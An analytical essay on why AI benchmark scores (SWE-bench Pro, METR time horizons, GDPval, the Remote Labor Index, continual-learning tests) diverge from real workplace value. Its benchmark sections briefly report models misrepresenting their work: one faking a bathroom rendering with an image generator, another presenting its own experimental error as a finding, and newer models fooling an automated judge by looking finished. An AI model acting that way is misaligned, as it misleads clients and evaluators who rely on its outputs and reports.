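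One task, which requires a program to print every warning through a new function, shows how strict the grading is. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and an older command for the rest. Users would see the same text, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejection, so the fix failed. A reviewer could probably have resolved the problem with one comment, so a fix that scores zero can still save most of the work.

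Strict tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

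Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. These faults mostly cause good work to fail. Other tests checked so little that an unfinished fix could pass, and the engineers most often named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The other faulty tasks, 24.7% of the benchmark, had faults that mostly cause good work to fail. The best model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, so these faults could account for all its failures.

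A score of 80% on this benchmark could be too high as well as too low. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, and a model that passed all of those, plus every task with lenient tests, would reach 75.3%. The other five points or so must come from tasks whose tests required something that the instructions left out or contradicted. The model may have guessed well on those tasks, or it may have seen the solutions during training, a problem OpenAI had already found with SWE-bench Verified.

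A similar objection applies to FrontierCode, because its instructions are deliberately short and the one about warnings did not state the rule that Opus 4.8 broke. Cognition replies that a human contributor would work out such rules from the same code. Its task writers also try to write valid solutions that differ from their own, and they loosen the grading if those solutions fail. METR also checked for wrongly failed work, and found that maintainers would have accepted the model's fix in one of 27 problems where it had failed the tests. This suggests such errors are rare, but 27 problems are too few to rule out a much higher rate.

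### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR's 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time come from tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks. These are strong results, but automatic checking could miss the kinds of faults the maintainers found.

METR therefore added its judgment tasks, which software cannot grade. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". Yet METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Both can be true if a design can meet the minimum standard but still not be one a researcher would choose to run.

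Moving from below the bar to just above it in a year is quick progress, but it is not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI found a similar divide when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no outside tools, had not sped up in the same way, though Epoch had too little earlier data to be confident.

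### Statistical problems with time horizons

Even on software tasks, a time horizon is an estimate that depends on several assumptions. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this with

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is a model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α is the model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f is a curve that the data determine. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Using results from 26 models on 228 tasks, they found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although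 both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did. The curves mostly change the estimates for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and do not contradict the exponential trend. But f could become flat or steep again on tasks longer than those METR has tested, so a one-month horizon might be much easier or harder to reach than the trend implies. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent real work, and a better curve can't test that assumption.

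The human completion times are another source of error. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for such uncertainty. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a practice that could also change the doubling time.

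METR's estimates also depend on its methods. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the estimates miss real improvements because METR does not test models in Claude Code or Codex, the scaffolds that many programmers use.

Horizons at 80% reliability are even less certain. METR explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit the two ends separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but predict very different futures, and that the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. Naam's comparison with company data uses 80% horizons, so if they are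 ten times too long, the error would account for much of the gap he found.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve cannot show how a model fails within a task. If a model has an even chance of success on every task, a user who can recognise a good answer has an 87.5% chance of getting one within three tries. If it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, as GPT-5 mostly did, trying again is pointless, but a user who learns which tasks suit the model can rely on it for those. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated runs of the same task. GPT-5's pattern seems to be common in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

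### How much of the gap this could explain

The maintainer study suggests that benchmark overstatement explains some of the gap in software, though probably less than half of it. In the earlier example, a benchmark score of 0.8 led to a gain of 0.08, a tenfold loss. Transfer of 0.58 would account for a 1.7-fold loss. The remaining loss, about sixfold, would have to come from adoption, the share of work covered, and the return, although poor transfer would probably have lowered adoption too.

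Time horizons are much more sensitive. Suppose maintainers accept 58% of the successes at every task length, and take β = 1 in METR's original curve. The chance of producing acceptable work is then

0.58 / (1 + t/h)

This equals one half when t is about 0.16h, so a 27-hour horizon shrinks to a little over 4 hours. With transfer of 0.7 it would be about 11 hours, and with 0.5 it would fall to zero. In all of these cases, even the shortest tasks would fall below 80% reliability. A forecaster who uses horizons to predict when AI can do a job could therefore be far off even if the benchmark overstates success by less than half. This calculation applies a result from short fixes to much longer tasks, so it only illustrates how sensitive horizons are to such overstatement.

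The human-written fixes in METR's study changed about 17 lines of code on average, in mature projects with demanding maintainers. Transfer could be lower for large changes, where there is more to get wrong, and higher for a script that an office worker will run only once. It could also be higher for current models, which are more than a year newer than the ones METR tested. METR's results suggest larger shortfalls for work that needs judgment, but they don't provide a number for the formula. Because the maintainers judged only code, their verdicts can't explain why AI has added so little in fields such as law, medicine or accounting.

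## Tests built from paid work, and why their verdicts differ

Outside software, the nearest equivalents to the maintainers' verdicts come from tests researchers have built from paid work. Three of these cover a wide range of tasks. GDPval, from OpenAI, compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects. Epoch's Automation Reports use tasks that its own staff do.

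The same model can do very well on one of these tests and very poorly on another. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model's work matched or beat a professional's in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. The difference has to come from the tasks, the scoring rules, or the tools and money that the testers provided. Slow adoption can't explain it, because both results are for the same model.

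### How the tests work

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Freelancers supplied 240 projects they had already finished | Epoch chose 11 tasks its staff do regularly |
| What the model gets | A request, usually with reference files | The client's brief and files | A task for which it has to gather context and use tools |
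| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who don't know which work is the AI's | Three trained evaluators, who compare the AI's work with the freelancer's | Epoch, by the standards it sets for employees |
| What counts as success | Work at least as good as the professional's | Work at least as good as the freelancer's, which a reasonable client would accept | Work that meets every item on a checklist, or rubric |

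Scores on GDPval were high from the start. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *GDPval* and found that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI counts ties as successes, which raises these figures slightly. Two equally good workers who tied in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly would each score 60%.

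The RLI's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good as the paid professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI agents in October 2025. The best, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Freelancers had charged $1,720 in total for these mostly cheap projects, about 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

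Nine months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Another figure in circulation, 16.1%, dates from when US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives higher scores for newer models: 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, 2026. With 240 projects, luck could easily account for the half-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, but not for the jump to 41.3%.

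Epoch's results are the least encouraging. The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own tasks. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October 2026 Epoch tested six models on a wider set of tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that these ranged from graphic design to drafting short research articles. The leading models' 65% score came from this test. No model reached the employee standard then or in November.

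That last result partly reflects how Epoch chose its tasks. It had already removed basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch had kept it, Fable 5.1 would have passed one task out of twelve, or 8%. Its RLI score is 17.9%, and with only twelve tasks the two results are compatible.

### Self-contained tasks and whole projects

Much of the difference between GDPval and the RLI comes from the kind of work each one tests. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering specific kinds of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, and they accept that models are close to human level on these. An RLI project is a complete commission, such as a 3D model of an engagement ring or a one-minute animated advertisement. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9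 hours and $633.

Many projects also require specialised software. A language model can write a report directly, but to edit a video it has to operate a program and then watch the result. In 2025 the agents' few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts. The agents did badly where they had to inspect something visual or interactive to find their own mistakes, as in architecture and game development. A test made up mainly of documents would not reveal this weakness.

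The freelancers' work may also set an unusually high standard. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from experienced freelancers, who probably chose pieces they were proud of. The researchers then discarded more than half of it. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes. If a second freelancer also passed 68% of the time, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be about 61% of that freelancer's score.

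The RLI is still easier than most jobs in some ways. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both GDPval and the RLI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. An architect who produces floor plans, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and deal with the builder when the plan doesn't fit the site.

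The choice of occupations also affects a benchmark's verdict. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark covers fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but explaining why AI has added little to national output requires testing the fields that make up most of that output, including those where AI is of little use.

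### One set of files, three scores

Different scoring rules can produce different verdicts on the same work. In one RLI project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and asked for a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface textures.

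Three judges could give these files three different scores. Suppose the first sees only the finished pictures, without knowing who made them, and prefers GPT-5.5's to the architect's. Under a rule based on preference, GPT-5.5 wins and scores 100%. The second uses a rubric with five items: a plan with dimensions, furniture layouts, a realistic picture, a sound 3D model, and a picture that matches the model. If the files meet the first three, they score 60%. The third has to decide whether a client would accept the work, opens the 3D model and rejects everything, so the score is zero.

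GDPval's judges see the files and not just a picture, so they might have caught the fake too. But even when judges see everything, preferring a piece of work to a weaker one doesn't show that a customer would pay for it. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts and would have beaten them in a direct comparison, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because of its crude, rounded prongs.

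Preferences and rubric scores can also rank models differently. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic lists both a rubric score and an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have almost the same rubric scores, 61.2% and 61.8%. But Opus 5.5's Elo rating is 189 points higher, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer its work about three times out of four. Fable 5.2 has a higher rubric score than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower Elo rating.

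### Partial credit

Epoch's 65% and the RLI's much lower numbers are easier to reconcile than they look. If a deliverable has to meet n requirements, and a model meets each one independently with probability r, the chance that it meets all of them is

P(accept) = rⁿ

With ten requirements and r = 0.65, the chance of meeting all of them is 1.3%. A model can do about two thirds of what an employer wants and almost never produce work that the employer can use unchanged. Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the job will fail several at once. The rate of complete success would therefore be higher than the formula implies, but still well below 65%.

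The formula also shows how acceptance can rise suddenly. With ten requirements, the RLI's scores of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% correspond to values of r of about 0.69, 0.83 and 0.92. Acceptance rose more than sixteenfold while r rose by a third. Rubric scores would have improved steadily over the same period.

Both ways of scoring are valid, but they measure different things. Partial credit better shows how useful a model is as an assistant, provided that someone can find and fix what is missing, which can be hard. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and capped the tested models' output at too short a length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% may come mostly from the easier items. They found, for example, that models could suggest promising research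 directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the RLI but gave them up because, especially in design work, a deliverable could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead, which makes the result closer to a client's decision but harder for outsiders to check. They also keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers can't train on them. Epoch AI's directory of benchmarks labels its entry *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info", whereas it marks some other benchmarks as verified or flawed.

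### Human and automated judges

Evaluators on the RLI agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. In 2025 the researchers guarded against false successes by auditing every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted.

As AI work improves, judging it gets harder. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, which is long enough to notice that a video runs eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, but perhaps not to find a wrong measurement in a convincing floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. If evaluators miss subtle faults, the RLI will overstate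 the performance of strong models more than that of weak ones.

The Center for AI Safety found this pattern in an automated judge it had built. The judge was an AI agent that was supposed to open both deliverables in the proper software and inspect them as a client would. The Center adjusted the agent's threshold until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%. When the Center applied the same judge to two newer models, the scores were far too high.

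| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by 2.3, though it ranked models in nearly the right order. It also exaggerated progress, rating Opus 4.8 about six times as good as the earlier models, while human evaluators put the improvement at 2.5 times. The center attributes the error to current agents' difficulty operating 3D software, which affects the judge as well as the models it grades. To discover that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry.

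This directly measures benchmark overstatement, and it is worrying because the judge was accurate when its builders checked it. Newer models had apparently improved faster at making work look finished than at finishing it. Any benchmark that relies on an AI judge could go wrong in the same way unless people keep rechecking the judge against new models. The problem may be smaller for documents, which a language model can read directly. On GDPval, according to the center, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

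### Success did not fall with task length

The RLI includes the hours that freelancers spent on each project, so the Center for AI Safety could check whether METR's assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI holds for other kinds of work. It found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Because success rates didn't fall with project length, there is no length at which they drop to 50%, so a time horizon can't be calculated.

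The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. The result may therefore reflect the mix of fields. Longer projects could still be harder within a single field, such as animation or architecture, but the models had completed too few projects in each field to tell.

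Either way, forecasters can't use a software horizon to predict success on freelance work. If β is 1 in METR's curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon should pass about 70% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, the length of the median RLI project. The best RLI score is 41.3%, and it was 15.8% in July, when models were already completing long software tasks. METR's figures may be right about software, but they are little help in predicting how long AI will take to learn interior design.

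### What the rapid rise implies

Part of the rise in RLI scores comes from a test setup that gets more out of the agents. In 2025 the testers let each agent spend up to $30 on a project. By July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if needed, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They ran in Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for operating graphical software.

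The most important addition may have been a second agent, a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves it or the money runs out. This should especially help prevent the crude failures of 2025, when 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. The center found that the critic improved results, but it tested only new models in the new set-up, so its scores don't show how much of the rise came from the models. Anthropic's table doesn't give the budget or the judges behind Fable 5.2's score, so it is also hard to tell how much of the latest jump came from the model.

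If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, because a client would also have paid for the failures. Freelancers charged $633 on average. At a 41.3% success rate and the same spending, the cost per accepted deliverable would fall to about $360. Fable 5's actual cost was lower than $950, because the center set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. But the client would also have to work out which deliverables to accept, without a professional's version to compare them with.

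For late 2025, the RLI results strongly favour limited ability over slow adoption as the explanation. The freelancers supplied briefs and files with enough information to do the job, no lawyer had to approve the purchase, and no firm had to reorganise. The models still failed at work that clients had paid for. High scores in mathematics or programming were a poor guide to what they could do in design, video or architecture.

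That conclusion was soon out of date. In just over a year, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the best model would succeed on 90% of projects in the second half of 2027. This forecast is fragile because the budgets and scaffolds changed along the way, and even a human might not reach 90%. But even at half that pace, little of today's shortfall would remain by the end of 2028.

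A rise this fast also changes how to interpret low use of AI. A design studio that tried a model in October 2025 and rejected it judged its quality correctly. If the studio still relies on that trial a year later, it may be refusing a model that can complete two projects in five. In that case, the cause of its low use has shifted from limited ability to diffusion lag. National statistics will take time to reflect the rise in ability. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so the productivity figures for the third quarter include none of its work.

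## Missing context and learning on the job

A freelance project comes with a brief and files, so the Remote Labor Index could give models most of what the freelancers had. Employees usually get much less in writing and find out what their employer wants by asking questions and making mistakes. In a June 2025 essay on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argues that models' inability to learn this way is a major reason they add so little at work. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce the show.

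Patel gave the models small jobs, such as tidying automatic transcripts, picking clips to post, and drafting essays with him a passage at a time. He rated their work 5 out of 10. Within a session, the model began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs, but it didn't keep what it had learned for the next session, so he still hires a person to rewrite transcripts. His human editors became very good because they noticed small things for themselves and thought about what the audience liked. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence.

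He considers written instructions a poor substitute. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never played. No pupil would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Benchmark scores can't show this weakness if every task starts from scratch and the prompt contains everything the model needs to know. Suppose a firm hires a video editor and also tries out a model. On the first day, it accepts 40% of the editor's cuts and 60% of the model's. Six months later, the editor knows the presenter's taste and when viewers lose interest, and the firm accepts 90% of the editor's cuts. If the model has retained nothing from its earlier work, the firm still accepts 60% of its cuts. The firm would be right to keep the editor, even though a benchmark that resembles the first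 day would correctly rank the model higher.

### Three claims about context

"The model lacks context" can mean three different things, and they have different remedies.

| Claim | Example | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks information | Nobody gave it the channel's style rules | The firm, by writing the rules down and connecting its systems |
| The model can't use the information it has | It has the rules but breaks them halfway through a long video | Mainly the developer |
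| The model doesn't improve lastingly from experience | It repeats a mistake that the firm corrected last month | The developer, or whoever builds its memory software |

People who favour the diffusion-lag explanation can say that a model lacks information because firms haven't yet done the integration work to supply it. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, goes further and calls Patel's difficulties a "skill issue" that affects only people who don't fully use the tools. Patel counts even missing information against the model, since new employees also start without it and learn it as they work. Both sides would count a failure to use available information as a limit of the model. The third claim is about continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job without a new training run by the developer. Patel sees its absence as a fundamental gap, while his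 critics think better software or further training can fill much of it.

In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes an exchange that shows why the two sides classify the same case differently. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel objected that another lab prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build a new training process for that lab, and then another for the next small task. A human assistant would need only a few corrections from a colleague. The researcher may be right that a model can learn the skill, and Patel may be right that teaching it this way isn't worth the effort.

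### When the prompt contains everything

One way to test these claims is to give a model all the information it needs. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks based on them. The one model tested without this material solved less than 1% of the tasks. When given the material, GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7%. Many failures occurred because models didn't use information in the prompt.

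The models struggled even though they had nearly all the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the material, and found only 0.4% that a reader could not have derived from them. The models also had room for the material, which averaged 10,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or roughly 8,000 words. Twelve existing methods for helping models with such tasks did little better than putting everything in the prompt.

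However, tasks had 16.6 requirements on average, and a model got no credit for a task unless it met all of them. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, by the same arithmetic as for freelance projects. Some of the material also deliberately contradicted real facts, which company handbooks rarely do. Still, giving GPT-5.1 more documents would not prevent the mistakes it made.

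### When the model keeps its experience

Measuring learning requires a comparison between a model that remembers its earlier tasks and the same model without that memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system both ways on sequences of related problems in six fields, and defined

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

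In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. A model that works this out early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a complete record of its earlier work, gained an average of 25.4% of the possible improvement from experience. That percentage is based on a theoretical maximum score, so it doesn't measure how the model compares with a person. The model learned clearly in three fields, but memory made almost no difference in poker, work on a codebase or studies of disease. Models also tended to hold on to early mistakes after feedback had shown they were wrong.

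*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did include people. Its 20 text games have hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. Models played each game five times, or ten if it was especially hard.

| Player | Peak score | Average score | Improvement from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
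| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Top human results | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |

The leading models improved about as much as the top human players, who reached higher peaks and tried more varied strategies. The models' improvement depended on access to earlier rounds. When an older model, Claude Opus 5, had no record of earlier rounds, its scores fell by 5.1 points. They rose by 11.4 points when it could read the full history, and by 21.3 in OpenCode, a scaffold that lets the model decide when to review old feedback or run calculations.

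This is good evidence against the claim that models can't learn from experience at all. But ten rounds of a game are very different from six months in a job, and a game gives a clear score, whereas an employer may say only that a video "feels slow". In much office work, the details also change while the underlying rules stay the same, and Li and colleagues found that models could learn more slowly when a game's characters or layout changed in this way between rounds.

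*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Professionals wrote 120 sequences of five linked assignments, and a model has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, a chip engineer first compares two versions of a processor design, then uses the findings to diagnose a bug, adapt the fixes and write a notice for customers. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments and completing 23.3% of the sequences. It had two attempts at each assignment and got feedback if the first failed.

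Having to pass five separate assignments in a row would produce a similar decline in these scores even if the models forgot nothing they had learned. When Opus 5 reached an assignment, it passed the first 86% of the time and the next four 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the time, so its pass rate did not fall steadily. Later assignments have more requirements, but the sequences that were hardest for Opus 5 had already dropped out, so these rates can't show how much it learned. According to the paper, measuring that would take a second run in which the agent's memory is reset before each sequence.

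In the same test, completion also depended on the scaffold, which is software that a customer can choose. Across six models, average completion was 28.2% in a scaffold called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in one called OpenClaw. A firm that chose the less effective scaffold could easily attribute its poor results to the model.

### Longer windows, notes and retrieval

The simplest reply to Patel is to let the model read more. Anthropic's Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models learn and adapt very well within a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. He thought the obstacle to longer windows was the computing needed to run them. But a million tokens may not cover six months of work. An employee who reads, hears and writes a total of 20,000 words a day would go through 2.5 million words, or about 3.3 million tokens, in 125 working days, not counting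 images or video.

More context might not be enough either. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that no amount of context lets a model reach ideas far outside those its training equipped it to consider. The games with perverse rules are some evidence against this, although their rules are simpler than a new branch of science.

Written notes take up less room than a full record, but they leave things out. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked hard on because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Asawa and colleagues measured a similar loss: Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% from its own notes and 25.4% from the full record, while GPT-5.4 gained 7.8% and 20.1%. In one of Li and colleagues' games, a system tried a recipe that failed and then wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the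 full record, it could have reconsidered.

Notes don't always do worse than the full history, though. One method that turned each game into a few short lessons gave Opus 5 a 12.3-point improvement, compared with 11.4 points from the full history. Newer models may also take better notes. When Anthropic had models play the card game Slay the Spire, a file of their own notes helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8.

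Retrieval systems store many small memories and look up the relevant ones for each task. Mem0, which fetches ten at a time, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, almost the same as the full record did, at about the same cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain records beat dedicated memory systems. That is true of most systems they tried, but not clearly of Mem0. The full record of a few dozen problems mostly still fits in the context window, so any advantage of retrieval would be hard to see. Retrieval would matter more over several months.

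### Training on a company's own data

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data and changes its weights, the internal numbers that store what it has learned. In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, though nobody had yet made it an easy feature to use. If he is right, Patel's problem was partly the lack of a product, which is closer to diffusion lag than to a fundamental limit. Greenblatt accepts that people learn more from each example than models do and are better at judging their own work, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are already shrinking.

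According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the startup Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into a model so that the model knows the company as well as an employee who has worked there for several years. A long-standing problem with such training is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites earlier skills. Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer who co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Engram and Sutton both have a product to promote. The three tests of learning across tasks all left the models' weights unchanged, so they are not evidence for or against fine-tuning.

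Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on each kind. But Patel expects less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear in that case, because models trained on many separate subtasks still couldn't build up context in a particular firm. He also argues that AI companies' spending on training models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel would be largely pointless if the companies expected models to learn such skills on the job soon.

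Patel concedes that cost is another explanation for that spending, since it is cheaper to teach a common tool once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that practice on enough different tasks might itself teach models how to learn. This would be easy to check by testing whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar work faster without further training.

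### Forecasts, and what models still can't do

Patel expects gradual progress. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people's ability to learn could take another five to ten years. In his June essay, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor with six months on the job would understand his channel as well as a human with the same experience. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research itself.

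Others doubt that this is the main bottleneck. Greenblatt thought that most useful tasks were limited by something else, such as models getting confused during long pieces of work. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel.

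The 2026 results weaken Patel's argument on short, well-scored tasks but leave it largely untested on long jobs. Opus 5's run through *Continual Learning Exam* took 59 hours. None of these tests followed a model through months of work for one employer, with vague feedback and changing priorities, or compared it with a new employee who started on the same day. Until somebody does this, a firm can't tell from benchmark scores whether a model that beats a new hire in the first week will still be ahead in the sixth month.

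## Controlled trials of workers with and without AI

Most firms that use AI give it to their existing staff, who can fix its mistakes or ignore it. Benchmarks test models on their own, so their scores are a poor guide to how much AI helps these workers. Randomised trials measure this directly. Researchers randomly choose which workers or tasks get access to AI, then compare speed, output or quality with and without it.

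Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) found that office workers who used an AI assistant more than 100 times in 20 weeks increased their activity in programs such as Word by 21%. But someone with a long report to write will use both Word and the assistant more, so the assistant may not have caused the increase. In a trial, chance alone decides who gets access to AI, so the difference between the two groups' results estimates uplift, the change in a worker's speed or output caused by that access.

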